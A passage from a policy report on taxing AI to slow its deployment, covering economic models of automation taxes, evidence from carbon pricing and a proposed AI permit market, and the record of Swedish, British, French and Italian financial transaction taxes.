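| Workers can't change occupation | 5.1% | 30 years | 26 days |
| Workers can't borrow | About 7% | About 25 years | 36 days |
| Workers leave disrupted jobs slowly | 10% | 35 years or more | 50 days |
| Robots widen wage inequality | 3.7% | No fixed end | 19 days |

Beraja and Zorzi's 7% tax has a much larger effect in their own model because the technology there gets cheaper slowly. The cost of automating falls only about 5% of the way to its long-run level each year, so a 7% tax can offset a year or more of progress. Firms also expect the tax to fall, which gives them a reason to wait. But a firm deciding whether to use a language model that will cost half as much next year has little reason to care about a 7% tax or its expected fall.

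Firms may respond more strongly than the table suggests, as South Korean firms seem to have done. The rates in these models are also meant to balance workers' losses against lost output, not to produce a particular delay. Someone who wants a delay of a year or two for other reasons would need much higher rates and would have to accept more lost output than these models can justify.

### When layoffs cost other firms their customers

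One recent model, in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), does lead to a very large tax. It drops the condition that rules out externalities. Workers who lose their jobs buy less. A firm that replaces its staff with AI keeps all the savings on wages but bears only a small part of the lost sales, because most of those sales would have gone to its competitors. Every firm faces the same incentive, so together they automate more than is good for their own profits.

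The calculation needs five quantities. A worker costs w per task, and AI costs c. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products. Those who lose their jobs recover a share η of their lost pay through new work or benefits. The industry has N firms of equal size. Each automated task then reduces spending on the industry by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

and the tax per automated task that makes firms take this into account is

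τ* = ℓ(1 − 1/N).

The last factor is there because each firm already bears 1/N of the loss itself.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with an example in which AI costs 30% of a worker's wage (c = 0.3w), displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay (η = 0.3), and half of the income they still lack would have been spent on the industry's products (λ = 0.5). If a worker costs $100 per task, a firm saves $70 by using AI for $30. The displaced worker recovers $30, is left $70 short, and spends $35 less on the industry's products. In an industry with very many firms, the firm that automated the task bears almost none of that $35 loss in sales.

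Some tasks are harder to automate than others. Suppose each firm has 100 tasks, and the cost of fitting AI into them rises steadily from nothing for the easiest to $100 for the hardest. A firm acting alone automates until that cost uses up the whole $70 saving, which happens at 70 tasks. If the firms could decide together, they would also count the $35 in lost sales and stop at 35 tasks. Competition thus doubles the amount of automation, with these results for each firm:

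| | 35 tasks automated | 70 tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from using AI | $2,450 | $4,900 |
| Lost sales | $1,225 | $2,450 |
| Cost of fitting AI in | $612.50 | $2,450 |
| Change in profit | +$612.50 | $0 |

With 70 tasks automated, the owners are no better off than if nobody had automated anything. Their workers have lost twice as much pay as they would have if the firms had stopped at 35. If only one firm held back, it would lose the savings and still be hurt by its competitors' layoffs, so a voluntary agreement would be hard to sustain.

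The best tax in this example is $35 per task, equivalent to a tax of about 117% on the cost of AI. It raises the cost of using AI from $30 to $65 per task, so firms stop automating at 35 tasks. The best tax would be $30 with seven firms and $17.50 with two. A monopolist would need no tax because it bears the whole loss of sales itself.

The tax doesn't shrink as AI gets cheaper, because its formula depends on wages, not on the price of AI. If AI became free, firms in the example would automate all 100 tasks without the tax and 65 with it. A profits tax would not slow automation, because it takes the same share of profits however much a firm automates. In the model, a universal basic income wouldn't slow automation either. It would support people who lose their jobs, but it would add the same amount to spending whether or not a firm automated.

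### How much demand would disappear

The size of the tax depends heavily on how much of their pay displaced workers recover. If they recover 60% instead of 30%, the tax in the example drops from $35 to $20. At 90% it is $5, and at 100% it is zero. If workers moved to better-paid jobs, the formula would give a subsidy instead. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think a tax is more likely to be right than a subsidy, because evidence shows that workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses. They suggest spending the revenue on retraining, which would help workers recover more of their pay and so reduce the tax over time.

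The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spent half of their profits there and fitting AI into a firm cost nothing, the lost demand in the example would disappear. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that when fitting AI into a firm does cost something, owners' spending reduces the excess automation but doesn't end it. With seven firms, the number of automated tasks would fall only from 65 to about 61, well above the 35 that would be best for the firms jointly.

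But that comparison counts only one industry's profits. Money that owners spend elsewhere becomes revenue for other firms, and so does some of what the industry pays to AI suppliers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that including more industries would make the problem worse, because people who lose their jobs spend less in every industry. This is true only if the people who now receive the money spend and invest less of it than the workers did. That's plausible when profits go to wealthy shareholders, who save much of their income, but less so when companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres.

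Falling prices are another difficulty. In the basic model, firms make as many goods as before and sell them for less, so their lost revenue is partly a gain for customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that their measure misses such gains when AI raises output, but it misses them in the basic model too. A central bank or government could also replace some of the missing spending by cutting interest rates or running a larger deficit. In the model, this extra spending would raise profits but leave firms' reasons to automate unchanged.

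The argument is therefore strongest for a sudden wave of layoffs in which most people don't find comparable work and the owners save most of what they gain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that layoffs have not yet been large and fast enough to visibly reduce profits, and they call the problem a vulnerability, not a crisis under way. The $35 tax is better read as an illustration of how large the problem could become than as a rate for a legislature to adopt. To levy it, a tax office would also have to know how many tasks each firm had automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll and procurement records, but new firms would pose the same problem as under Gates's proposal.

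### When AI hurts better-paid workers

Robots mostly replaced low- and middle-wage workers, but AI can do much of the work of programmers, analysts and lawyers, who often earn more. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) show that this difference can reverse the usual advice on taxing automation. They divide workers into cognitive and manual and assume that AI lowers cognitive wages relative to manual ones, while ordinary machinery does the opposite.

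As long as cognitive workers are better off, the government wants to help manual workers, and AI makes this easier by narrowing the gap between the two groups. The best policy at this stage is to subsidise AI and tax ordinary machinery. Once AI has lowered cognitive wages enough that cognitive workers consider manual jobs, the government should instead tax AI and subsidise machinery and manual work. A universal basic income would not change either result.

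The paper's formal condition for the switch differs slightly from this description. The tax begins when the government is trying to help cognitive workers and manual workers are tempted to earn less to get the same help, which may not be exactly the moment described above. Growiec and colleagues calculate neither a tax rate nor an end date, and workers in their model can't change type, so the model offers little guidance on how to make such a tax temporary.

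Their result conflicts with the case for taxing AI early, and the disagreement is mainly about which workers lose first. If AI displaces low-paid call-centre workers before it affects lawyers, the reasoning in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* applies and the tax should start early. If it lowers the highest salaries first, a government that cares about inequality has a reason to let AI spread. The borrowing problem doesn't depend only on pay. A well-paid programmer with savings can wait for a new job more easily than a clerk can, but one with a large mortgage may not be able to.

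In *Steering Technological Progress*, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that a government should favour inventions that increase demand for poorly paid work, and that steering technology this way is worth more where the safety net is less efficient. Taxes are one way to do it, and a robot tax is an example. Korinek has since studied taxes on tokens with the economist Lee Lockwood.

Korinek and Stiglitz also conclude that steering eventually stops being worthwhile. Its benefits grow at first as machines reduce the value of labour, but they shrink beyond a threshold, and the government should then rely more on redistribution. For example, suppose a person earns $100 for a job, and raising enough tax to give someone $100 in cash wastes $43. If AI could do the job for $80, keeping the person in it wastes only $20, so protecting the job is cheaper than giving cash. If AI could do it for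 $10, keeping the person wastes $90, so cash is cheaper. The two options waste the same amount when the AI costs $57. A tax that protects jobs is therefore most useful while AI is only somewhat cheaper than people.

### Time for workers, not safety from AI

In all of these models, the harm from automation is lost income. None includes an AI system that escapes its developers' control or helps someone make a weapon. In the models with temporary taxes, the rate falls as workers retire, retrain or find new jobs, however dangerous the technology has become. A system that could design a new virus might replace hardly any workers, so a tax on replacing workers would barely affect it.

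The result that faster research is always welcome also depends on leaving out such dangers. Economists who model dangerous technologies include the chance of a catastrophe, which gives a reason to slow development itself. A government that wants time for displaced workers can use the automation models in this section to support a modest, temporary tax on automation, or a smaller subsidy. A government that wants time to make AI systems safe will need a different argument and probably a different tax base.

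## What carbon prices show about slowing an activity with a price

Economic models can only predict how firms would respond to a tax on automation. Carbon prices provide evidence from practice, because governments have charged for carbon dioxide emissions since 1990 and now run more than 70 schemes. Researchers have measured the effect of about 20 of these schemes on emissions. The results are encouraging for climate policy but less so for slowing AI deployment, largely because firms have cut emissions without cutting production.

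### Taxes and permit markets

A carbon tax sets the price of emissions and lets firms and households decide how much to emit. Governments usually tax the fuel, so nobody has to measure exhaust gases. Burning a litre of petrol always releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so Sweden's 1991 tax of 0.25 kronor per kilogram added 0.58 kronor to the price of a litre. Running the Swedish tax costs about 0.1% of its revenue, according to *Cars, Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions* (Andersson, 2017).

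In a permit market, also called cap-and-trade, the government limits total emissions and issues permits that add up to the limit. Suppose two factories emit 100 tonnes each and receive permits for 80 tonnes each. The first can cut up to 40 tonnes at €10 a tonne, while the second has to spend €50 for every tonne it cuts. If each cuts 20 tonnes, the cuts cost €1,200 in total. If the first cuts 40 tonnes and sells its 20 spare permits to the second for €30 each, emissions fall by the same amount, but the cuts cost only €400. A tax of €30 a tonne would lead to the same cuts.

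A tax fixes the price and leaves the quantity uncertain, while a permit market does the opposite. The price proved volatile in the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005 and covers more than 12,000 power stations and factories. Permits rose above €30, then lost half their value in April 2006, when it became clear that the limit was too loose to restrict emissions. By the end of 2007 they were almost worthless.

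### How far emissions fell

In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024) searched 16,748 papers and found 80 that compared emissions under a carbon price with estimated emissions without one. Across 21 schemes, emissions were 10.4% lower on average. Journals tend to favour striking results, and correcting for this reduces the average to 6.8%. Almost half the papers had design weaknesses, but excluding them barely changed the uncorrected average.

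The table gives the review's estimates for four schemes, before the correction.

| Scheme | Average price per tonne | Cut in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Permit market for power plants in the northeastern US | $3 | 21% |
| Eight pilot permit markets in China | Under $8 | 13.1% |
| British Columbia's carbon tax | $18 | 5.4% |
| EU permit market | $20 | 7.3% |

Within a single scheme, raising the price reduces emissions further. But the schemes with the lowest prices had the largest cuts, because conditions other than price also mattered. The American scheme started around the time shale gas became cheap, so power companies had an easy alternative to coal. China had many inexpensive ways to cut emissions and fewer policies already pushing firms to use them. The rate of an AI tax alone would likewise be a poor guide to the slowdown, because much would depend on what else customers could use.

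The evidence on individual taxes is less certain than it looks from the averages. British Columbia introduced its tax in 2008 at C$10 a tonne and raised it to C$30 by 2012. Pretis (2022), in *Does a Carbon Tax Reduce CO2 Emissions?*, compared the province with the rest of Canada and found that transport emissions fell by 5% using one method and by 19% in the long run using another. He found no clear fall in the province's total emissions. His test could easily miss a cut of 5% because it had only one taxed province and a few years of data, so his result and the review's may not conflict.

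Andersson compared Sweden with a group of rich countries without carbon taxes, weighted so that their transport emissions matched Sweden's before 1990. From 1990 to 2005, Sweden's transport emissions were 10.9% lower than the group's in an average year. Sweden also began charging 25% value-added tax on fuel in 1990, so Andersson attributes a cut of 6.3% to the carbon tax alone. Yu (2024), in *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the analysis with a stricter comparison group and estimated a 7.7% cut in transport emissions, but got inconclusive results for Sweden as a whole.

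In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) looked for sudden large drops in emissions in 41 countries, then checked which of about 1,500 policies might explain them. They found 69 drops and matched 63 to a policy. Taxes and other carbon prices were the only type of policy that did about as well alone as in combination in every sector. Bans, building codes and subsidies generally did better when combined with other measures, often pricing. The average drop was 19.4%, but this covers only the successes, and most of the 1,500 policies were not matched to any drop.

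### Strong responses that take years

The carbon prices behind these cuts were small compared with the price of fuel. British Columbia's C$30 tax added less than 7 cents to a litre of petrol, about 5% of the pump price at the time. Studies of fuel demand find that a 1% rise in price reduces use by 0.31% to 0.85% in the long run. A 5% rise should therefore cut use by about 1.5% to 4%, less than the lower of Pretis's two estimates for transport.

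Andersson found a similar pattern in Sweden, where drivers responded about three times as strongly to the carbon tax as to an equal change in the market price. New taxes get news coverage, and people expect them to last, while they know an oil price rise may reverse within months. A tax on AI might also have a larger effect than its rate suggests, as South Korea's credit cut seems to have had. A temporary tax would have less of this extra effect, although firms might postpone adopting AI until it ended.

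Much of the response to a carbon price comes late. Pretis estimates that each extra dollar per tonne cut transport emissions by 0.2% in the short run and 0.9% in the long run. A driver can make fewer trips this month but may not replace the car for ten years. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues also found larger cuts in studies that followed a scheme for longer, with each extra year adding roughly 0.6 percentage points. If AI users were equally slow to adjust, a tax meant to gain a year or two would end before it had most of its effect. AI users may well adjust faster, since cancelling a software subscription is easier than replacing a car.

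Even the larger cuts would only briefly delay a technology that is spreading quickly. If AI use doubled every year, a 10.4% cut would set it back by about two months, and a 21% cut, like the one in the northeastern United States, would set it back by about four.

### Cleaner factories that produce as much as before

*Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) compared French manufacturers in the EU permit market with similar firms outside it. The regulated firms cut emissions by 14% in 2005–2007 and 16% in 2008–2012, with no detectable fall in output or employment. They cut emissions mainly by investing in cleaner equipment. In 2009 interviews, more than 30% of managers reported changes such as reusing waste heat or running machinery more efficiently.

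Colmer and colleagues explain this with a model in which cleaner equipment is expensive to install but cheaper to run. A low carbon price doesn't justify switching, so firms pay more and produce a little less. At a higher price, firms switch, and their running costs then fall.

This is close to the ideal outcome for the climate, because the aim was to get rid of the emissions and keep the goods. A pacing tax on compute or electricity would aim to slow the activity itself, so similar gains in efficiency would defeat it. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, argue that American limits on chip exports have already led to such gains in China by pushing the developer DeepSeek to find much cheaper ways to train and run models. If a temporary tax had that effect, companies would keep the better methods after it ended and could then move faster than before. A tax on the models' answers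 would be harder to escape through efficiency.

### Leakage and free permits

Leakage is the movement of a taxed activity to untaxed places or forms. A French steelmaker could import its most polluting materials, lose customers to a foreign competitor, or shift work to a smaller plant outside the permit market. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, a summary by the French study's authors, reports that extra imports could explain at most 10% of the cut in emissions in 2008–2012. It also reports no sign of the lost output that would suggest leakage to competitors.

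California's permit market may have caused far more leakage. *The Effect of Carbon Pricing on Firm Emissions* (Martinsson, Strömberg and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Bartram and colleagues, which found that the market failed to reduce firms' emissions and moved a substantial amount of them to other US states. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues report a large cut in California's emissions, but a smaller one after correcting for publication bias, so the question is open. A company can shift production from California to Nevada more easily than from France to another continent. Some AI work is even easier to move, and Faivre and Cen warn that taxing data centres' electricity could send computation abroad.

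The French result is also weak evidence of what a high price would do, because permits cost between €8 and €15 for much of 2008–2012 and manufacturers received most of theirs free. Governments give away permits to discourage firms from leaving, and often base the number on how much carbon dioxide an efficient plant would release.

Suppose a plant emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, the benchmark is 1.5 tonnes, and a permit costs €70. Without free permits, the plant would pay €140 for each tonne of steel. With them, it pays €35. It still saves €70 for each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoids, so it has as much reason as before to become cleaner. But if it receives more free permits when it makes more steel, it has much less reason to make less steel. Free permits of this kind would make a pacing measure much weaker.

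Sweden tried to limit leakage with tax exemptions, which weakened its carbon tax. Because the rules capped their total payments, the top 10% of manufacturers by emissions paid little or nothing on an additional tonne. Many still had large tax bills, which lowered their operating profit margins by more than six percentage points on average. Martinsson and colleagues found that the top 10% reduced emissions per unit of sales only modestly, while the other 90% made much larger reductions. They calculate that Swedish manufacturing emissions in 2015 would have been about 30% higher without any carbon pricing, and that Sweden could have cut emissions considerably more without the exemptions. An AI tax with a maximum annual bill would have the same flaw, because a company that had reached the maximum could expand without paying more tax.

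### The EU's charge at the border

The EU is replacing free permits with a border adjustment, a carbon charge on imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions from making these goods, at a price that follows the EU permit price. They can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad.

From October 2023, importers only had to report emissions, but their imports have incurred the charge since 1 January 2026. They can buy the certificates from February 2027. The EU also began phasing out free permits in the affected industries, cutting them by 2.5% in 2026 and ending them by 2034. If the steel in the example came from abroad, the importer would owe about €38 per tonne in 2026 and €140 in 2034. A 2025 rule change exempted anyone importing less than 50 tonnes of most covered goods a year, which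 freed about 90% of importers from the system while keeping about 99% of the emissions in it.

Trading partners have resisted the EU charge and adapted to it. India and China call it protectionist, and Russia brought a complaint to the World Trade Organization in May 2025. That August, the United States obtained a promise of more flexible treatment in its trade deal with the EU. Carbon prices paid abroad reduce the bill, so governments that price carbon themselves can keep money that would otherwise go to Europe. Turkey and Brazil have passed laws to set up permit markets, and China has extended its national market to steel, cement and aluminium. The EU charge makes these changes more attractive, though it is not the only reason for them.

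A border adjustment protects producers only in their home market. The EU scheme gives no rebate on exports, so a European steelmaker selling in Asia still competes with firms that pay no carbon price. A border adjustment also relies on customs officers who can see and weigh the goods, so it would be hard to apply to an AI service delivered over the internet.

### Prices that governments froze or repealed

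British Columbia's consumer carbon tax lasted almost 17 years. The province froze the rate at C$30 from 2012 to 2018, then raised it to C$80 by 2024. It abolished the consumer tax on 1 April 2025, as Canada's federal government stopped requiring one. According to CFNR's *B.C. Cancels Carbon Tax, Aims for Affordable Climate Action* (2025), this took about 17 cents off a litre of fuel and affected the provincial budget by C$1.99 billion. In a statement from the Government of B.C., Premier David Eby called the tax effective but said "there is no longer support for the measure".

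The province kept its carbon price for large industrial emitters. The federal government did much the same, and it ended the consumer charge by setting the rates to zero through regulation, which did not require a change to the law (EY, 2025). People saw the consumer charge when they filled their cars or paid their heating bills. People seem to respond more strongly to a tax they can see, but such a tax is also easier to campaign against. France stopped raising its carbon tax in 2018 after the *gilets jaunes* ("yellow vests") protests over fuel prices.

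Taxes on industry face different pressure. In 1993, during a recession, Sweden cut the carbon tax rate for industry to a quarter of the general rate because it feared its firms would become less competitive. The general rate later became the highest in the world, at $132 a tonne in 2017. A tax on AI subscriptions would probably meet the kind of opposition that ended the Canadian charge, while governments would be more likely to grant exemptions from a tax on data centres.

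Lowering or repealing a carbon price can undo some of its benefits. Martinsson and colleagues found that Swedish firms' emissions per unit of sales rose when changes in the exemptions lowered what the firms paid for an additional tonne. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it two years later, after the opposition won an election promising to do so. Emissions from electricity rose again the following year, but the few studies of the Australian price are too weak to show how much it achieved.

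Other effects of a carbon tax continue after it ends. A factory won't remove an efficient boiler because the tax is gone, and a demolished coal plant won't reopen. Ending the tax also doesn't undo the emissions that it prevented in earlier years. A repealed AI tax would have less lasting effect, because firms that had postponed buying AI could then buy it. Its lasting benefit would be whatever researchers, lawmakers and workers had done with the extra time.

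### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm to the climate whether it comes from a car in Vancouver or a power station in Guangdong. A government can therefore charge everyone the same price per tonne and leave the cuts to those who can make them most cheaply. The harm from an hour of computing depends on its use, since the same chips could be used to forecast the weather, write advertisements or search for weaknesses in a bank's software.

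A uniform price on compute would first discourage the uses worth the least money, which are not necessarily the most dangerous. A student might give up a homework helper while a wealthy company continued a risky experiment. Faivre and Cen conclude that each harm from AI needs a tax designed for it, and that some harms, such as loss of privacy and discrimination, may not suit a tax. Discouraging harmless uses matters less if the aim is to slow AI deployment in general, since they also add to the pace of change.

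A tax on AI could also lose its effect faster than a carbon tax, because AI prices are falling. British Columbia's final rate added roughly a tenth to the price of petrol, and a driver would have noticed the difference for as long as the tax lasted. The falling price of an AI service could cancel a 10% tax within weeks, as in the earlier examples. Falling prices help a carbon tax, because they make solar panels, batteries and other alternatives to fossil fuels cheaper. With AI, the taxed product is getting cheaper, while the main alternative is often human labour, which is not getting cheaper.

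### A permit market for AI

In January 2026, Bornstein and Bedi proposed a permit market for AI. It would cover companies that run models above a certain scale, and each would receive free allowances for the electrical power it uses to serve customers. Companies could trade their allowances or save them for later years, and those that exceeded them would face heavy penalties. Bornstein and Bedi chose free allowances because they expect companies to move abroad if they have to buy allowances, a problem they call "AI leakage".

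The number of allowances would depend on how much computation a company performs and on a benchmark for power use per unit of computation. Suppose a company performs 100 units of computation and the benchmark is one watt per unit. It would receive 100 allowances. If its systems need only 0.8 watts per unit, it can sell 20 allowances or expand to 125 units. A competitor that also receives 100 allowances but needs 1.25 watts per unit has to buy 25 more or shrink to 80 units.

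Bornstein and Bedi offer a proof that companies would compute less under this system. If a unit of computation costs a to run and its allowance costs b, the amount a company chooses falls from

(k/a)^(1/(k+1)) to (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

where k measures how quickly extra computation reduces a model's errors. If k is 1 and the allowance costs as much as running the computation, use falls by 29%.

But the proof is for fixed allocations, while under the proposed formula a company that computes more receives more allowances. A company that exactly meets the benchmark receives one allowance for each one it uses, so the price of allowances gives it no reason to compute less. A more efficient company would profit from computing more. Basing each allocation on past use, as the EU does for its free permits, would delay this effect but not remove it.

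The proposal's aim is efficiency, not safety. Bornstein and Bedi want to reduce AI's emissions and help universities and small companies compete, and they exclude training because they think limiting it would damage research. They argue that weakening the dominance of a few large companies would make advanced AI safer, but cheaper AI from more suppliers would tend to speed up deployment. To slow deployment with a permit market, a government would have to fix the total amount of computation and stop giving companies more permits as they grow.

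## Sweden's tax on financial trading, and what avoidance did to it

Carbon prices mostly apply to things that are hard to move, such as power stations and steelworks. Trading in shares and currencies is more like AI use, because it is fast, digital and easy to do from another country. Several governments have taxed it, and some supporters wanted to reduce trading as well as raise revenue. Sweden's tax, which lasted from 1984 to 1991, is the best-known failure. Britain, France and Italy have kept similar taxes, largely because they chose a different tax base.

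### Tobin's sand in the wheels

The best-known argument for slowing finance with a tax comes from the American economist James Tobin. In 1972 he proposed a small tax on every exchange of one currency for another, and he repeated the proposal in a 1978 address, reprinted as *A Proposal for Monetary Reform* (2003). He argued that money crossed borders almost instantly, while goods, workers, prices and wages adjusted slowly. If a government cut interest rates to reduce unemployment, investors could move their money abroad before the cut had much effect. Tobin wanted to "throw some sand in the wheels" of the currency markets to give governments more control over their own economies.

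Suppose the tax is 1%. An investor who changes dollars into Deutschmarks and later changes them back pays about 2%. If she changes them back after three months, German bills have to yield 8 percentage points a year more than American ones to make up for the tax. Over a year they need to yield 2 points more, and over ten years only 0.2 points more a year. The tax therefore burdens short-term trading much more than long-term investment.

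The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Time for a Tobin Tax* (1999) lists two grounds for the proposal: steadier exchange rates, and revenue for international development. But Tobin's 1978 address mentions revenue in only one sentence, which suggests that the proceeds could go to international bodies such as the World Bank. Tobin expected people to find ingenious ways around the tax, but this didn't worry him much because evasion would cost money too. A trader who spends 1% to avoid a 1% tax has as much reason to trade less as one who pays it, although the government collects nothing. Avoidance therefore defeats a tax meant to slow an activity only if it is cheap.

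Tobin also wanted every country to charge the same rate. Under his plan, Britain would have taxed all currency trades in London, even those that didn't involve the pound. Sweden taxed trades in securities, not currencies, and it acted alone, so its experience doesn't test his proposal directly.

### A tax on Swedish brokers

Sweden charged a stamp duty on share purchases from 1908 until the end of 1978, and began taxing share trades again on 1 January 1984. Barr and Sellin, in *Throwing sand in the gears*, write that the government mainly needed revenue to reduce its deficit, and that trade unions resented the high pay in a financial sector they considered unproductive. Few people argued at the time that the tax would make share prices steadier, but Barr and Sellin think its supporters probably saw less trading and a smaller financial sector as benefits.

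The buyer and the seller each paid 0.5% of the value of a trade, so buying a share and later selling it cost 1%. In July 1986, parliament doubled the rates, which brought the cost to 2%.

The tax applied to the services of Swedish brokers. Campbell and Froot (1994), in *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes*, explain that Swedish investors needed a Swedish broker for any sizeable trade at home, but a New York pension fund could avoid the tax by buying shares in the Swedish company Ericsson through a London broker. A Swede who wanted to do the same had to establish a company or residence abroad, and then owed three times the usual round-trip tax on any money moved there.

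Umlauf (1993), in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market*, found that a large part of the trading moved to London after the 1986 increase. By 1990, London handled about half of all trading in Swedish shares. Campbell and Froot give the share that stayed in Stockholm, for large companies whose shares also traded in London and New York:

| Year | Tax on buying and selling | Stockholm's share, all shares | Stockholm's share, shares open to foreigners |
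|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2% | 61% | 47% |
| 1989 | 2% | 57% | 42% |
| 1990 | 2% | 56% | 42% |
| 1991 | 1% until December | 52% | 40% |
| 1992 | None | 56% | 50% |

These figures don't show how much trading London had before the tax. Stockholm's share of trading kept falling in 1991, after the rate was halved. In 1992 its share recovered only partly for all stocks, but rose above its 1988 level for stocks open to foreigners. Some of London's business would probably have been there without the tax, and some stayed after it ended. Campbell and Froot suggest that the response was slow because brokers needed time to build up staff and expertise in a new place.

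Records from a group of large American investors are better evidence. In 1987, they paid an average of 1.36% in tax to buy and sell Swedish shares, about two-thirds of the full 2%. By 1990, they paid 0.26%, although the official rate was the same. The tax led them to change brokers, but they went on trading Swedish shares about as much as before, relative to shares elsewhere.

Swedish investors found it harder to leave, and Campbell and Froot think that many of them simply traded less. In *The Impact of Transaction Costs on Turnover and Asset Prices*, Swan and Westerholm found that turnover rose from about 18% of the value of the shares to about 30% after the two cuts in 1991 that ended the tax, in line with their model's predictions. Some of the added trading had come back from London, so the increase overstates how much the tax had reduced worldwide trading in Swedish shares.

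### A tiny tax on bonds

In early 1987, the city of Stockholm lost 450 million kronor on interest-rate futures and options, and the insurer Folksam lost 300 million. Stig Malm, who chaired both Folksam and the national trade union council, then called for a tax to reduce "socially worthless activities" in the money market. The government extended its trading tax to bonds, short-term government bills and related contracts from January 1989.

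The new rates were very low. Buying and selling a long-term bond worth a million kronor cost 300 kronor in tax, compared with 20,000 kronor for the same value of shares. Yet in the tax's first week, bond trading was about 85% below its average for the summer of 1987, and trading in bond and bill futures was down by 98%. Trading in options on interest rates almost stopped.

Most of this business stayed in Sweden. A future is a standard contract, traded on an exchange, to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Two banks can make nearly the same bargain privately through a forward contract, which the tax did not cover. By mid-1989, traders had standardised their forwards to match the dates of the old futures. They also moved into debentures and variable-rate notes, which were untaxed too.

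The Finance Ministry had forecast that the bond tax would raise 1.5 billion kronor a year. The tax raised about 50 million, or 3% of the forecast. The government also worried that the tax was making its own borrowing more expensive, and abolished it in April 1990, after fifteen months. The tax on shares, which had also raised disappointing revenue, ended in December 1991.

The bond tax was less than a fiftieth of the tax on shares, but it drove away trading faster because avoiding it cost almost nothing. Moving share trading to London took years, so a pacing tax that lasted only a year or two might end before such a move had gone far. But bond traders needed only months to avoid their tax, and much of the drop in futures trading came before the tax started.

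### Less trading, but no steadier prices

According to Umlauf, volatility, the size of price swings, did not fall when Sweden introduced the tax on shares. Barr and Sellin tested a longer period, using share prices from 1970 to 1995 and Treasury bill prices from 1985 to 1994. At first, the tax seemed to have made share prices more volatile and bill prices less volatile. Both effects disappeared when they used a method that allowed for the very large price swings common in financial markets.

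Swan and Westerholm found that daily price swings shrank when trading became cheaper, which suggests that the tax had made them worse. They also describe a 1994 study by Lindgren of fourteen stock markets, in which taxes above 0.5% increased volatility and lower ones made no clear difference. A tax can discourage the traders who correct mistaken prices as well as those who cause them. The evidence doesn't settle whether Sweden's tax did harm, but it doesn't support the hope that less trading would steady prices.

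### Britain taxes the transfer of ownership

Britain has had a stamp duty since 1694. Today, the buyer of a share in a British company pays 0.5% of the price. The duty applies to the legal transfer of ownership, wherever the trade takes place and whoever the broker is, so an American who buys a British share in New York still owes it. A London broker can trade Swedish or Japanese shares without paying it. Traditionally, the transfer had no legal force without the official stamp, so a buyer who didn't pay couldn't be sure of owning the share.

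The American investors who had learned to avoid most of the Swedish tax paid close to the full British rate. Britain's stamp duty on shares raised £830 million in 1992–93, nearly 0.4% of the value traded.

Investors can still reduce the duty they pay. They can hold American depositary receipts, which are certificates that represent British shares held by a bank. Britain charges triple duty when the shares are deposited, but later trades in the receipts are free of duty. In late 1992, these receipts made up 16% of trading in British shares. Investors can also use futures and options, which let them bet on share prices without buying the shares.

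Estimates of the effect on trading are large but rough. Campbell and Froot use studies of how trading responds to its cost to calculate that turnover could be less than half of what it would be without the duty. They warn that one of the main studies began by estimating 37 quantities from 83 observations. As a cruder comparison, they note that London's turnover in 1992, relative to the value of the shares in its market, was 62% of New York's. They do not estimate the effect on volatility.

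### France and Italy follow the company

France's tax, introduced in August 2012, applies to purchases of shares in companies headquartered in France and worth more than €1 billion, wherever the trade takes place. France extended the tax to depositary receipts in December 2012. The rate was 0.2% at first and has been 0.4% since April 2025.

Early studies found that trading in the taxed shares fell by as much as 30%. The Paris School of Economics' *The Impact of the French Securities Transaction Tax on Market Liquidity and Volatility* gives a figure of about 20%. Eichfelder, Noack and Noth (2022), in *The Impact of Financial Transaction Taxes on Stock Markets*, argue that such estimates capture a temporary drop rather than a lasting one. Investors knew about the tax months ahead and bought shares shortly before it started, so trading was unusually low just afterwards. The 2022 paper puts the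 longer-run fall at about 3%, all of it in the less heavily traded shares, and this estimate is statistically weak.

Most researchers found that France's tax had little or no effect on volatility. Eichfelder and colleagues report weak evidence of a lasting reduction, and Becchetti, Ferrari and Trenta, in *The impact of the French Tobin tax*, found smaller price swings within the day. After France raised the tax in 2025, AMAFI's *Financial Transaction Tax* (2025) reported that trading fell 10% to 13% relative to other European countries and that volatility did not change significantly. AMAFI is a financial industry association with an interest in a lower rate, and the increase came just before new American tariffs caused turmoil in the markets.

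The French tax may have led people to hold shares for longer. *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity* (Colliard and Hoffmann, 2017) found that shares moved from short-term to long-term investors, though this didn't make the market work any better. *Mostly Good Robin Hood* (Do, 2025) found that French companies invested more after the tax and made more and better acquisitions, especially where ownership had shifted to long-term investors. These results are closer to what supporters of such taxes hoped for than anything researchers found in Sweden.

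Italy followed in March 2013 with a tax on shares in Italian companies worth at least €500 million, again regardless of where the trade takes place. In the first year, the rate was 0.12% for trades on an exchange and 0.22% for private trades. Cappelletti, Guazzarotti and Tommasino (2016), in *The stock market effects of a securities transaction tax*, compared companies above and below the €500 million line. They found no change in the volume of trading on the exchange, but more volatility and a wider gap between buying and selling prices. They suspect that some private trades moved to the exchange for its lower rate, which would hide a fall in total trading. *Curbing the growth of stock trading*, which covers the same market from 2011 to 2013, found that the tax had no meaningful effect on volatility or the ease of trading.

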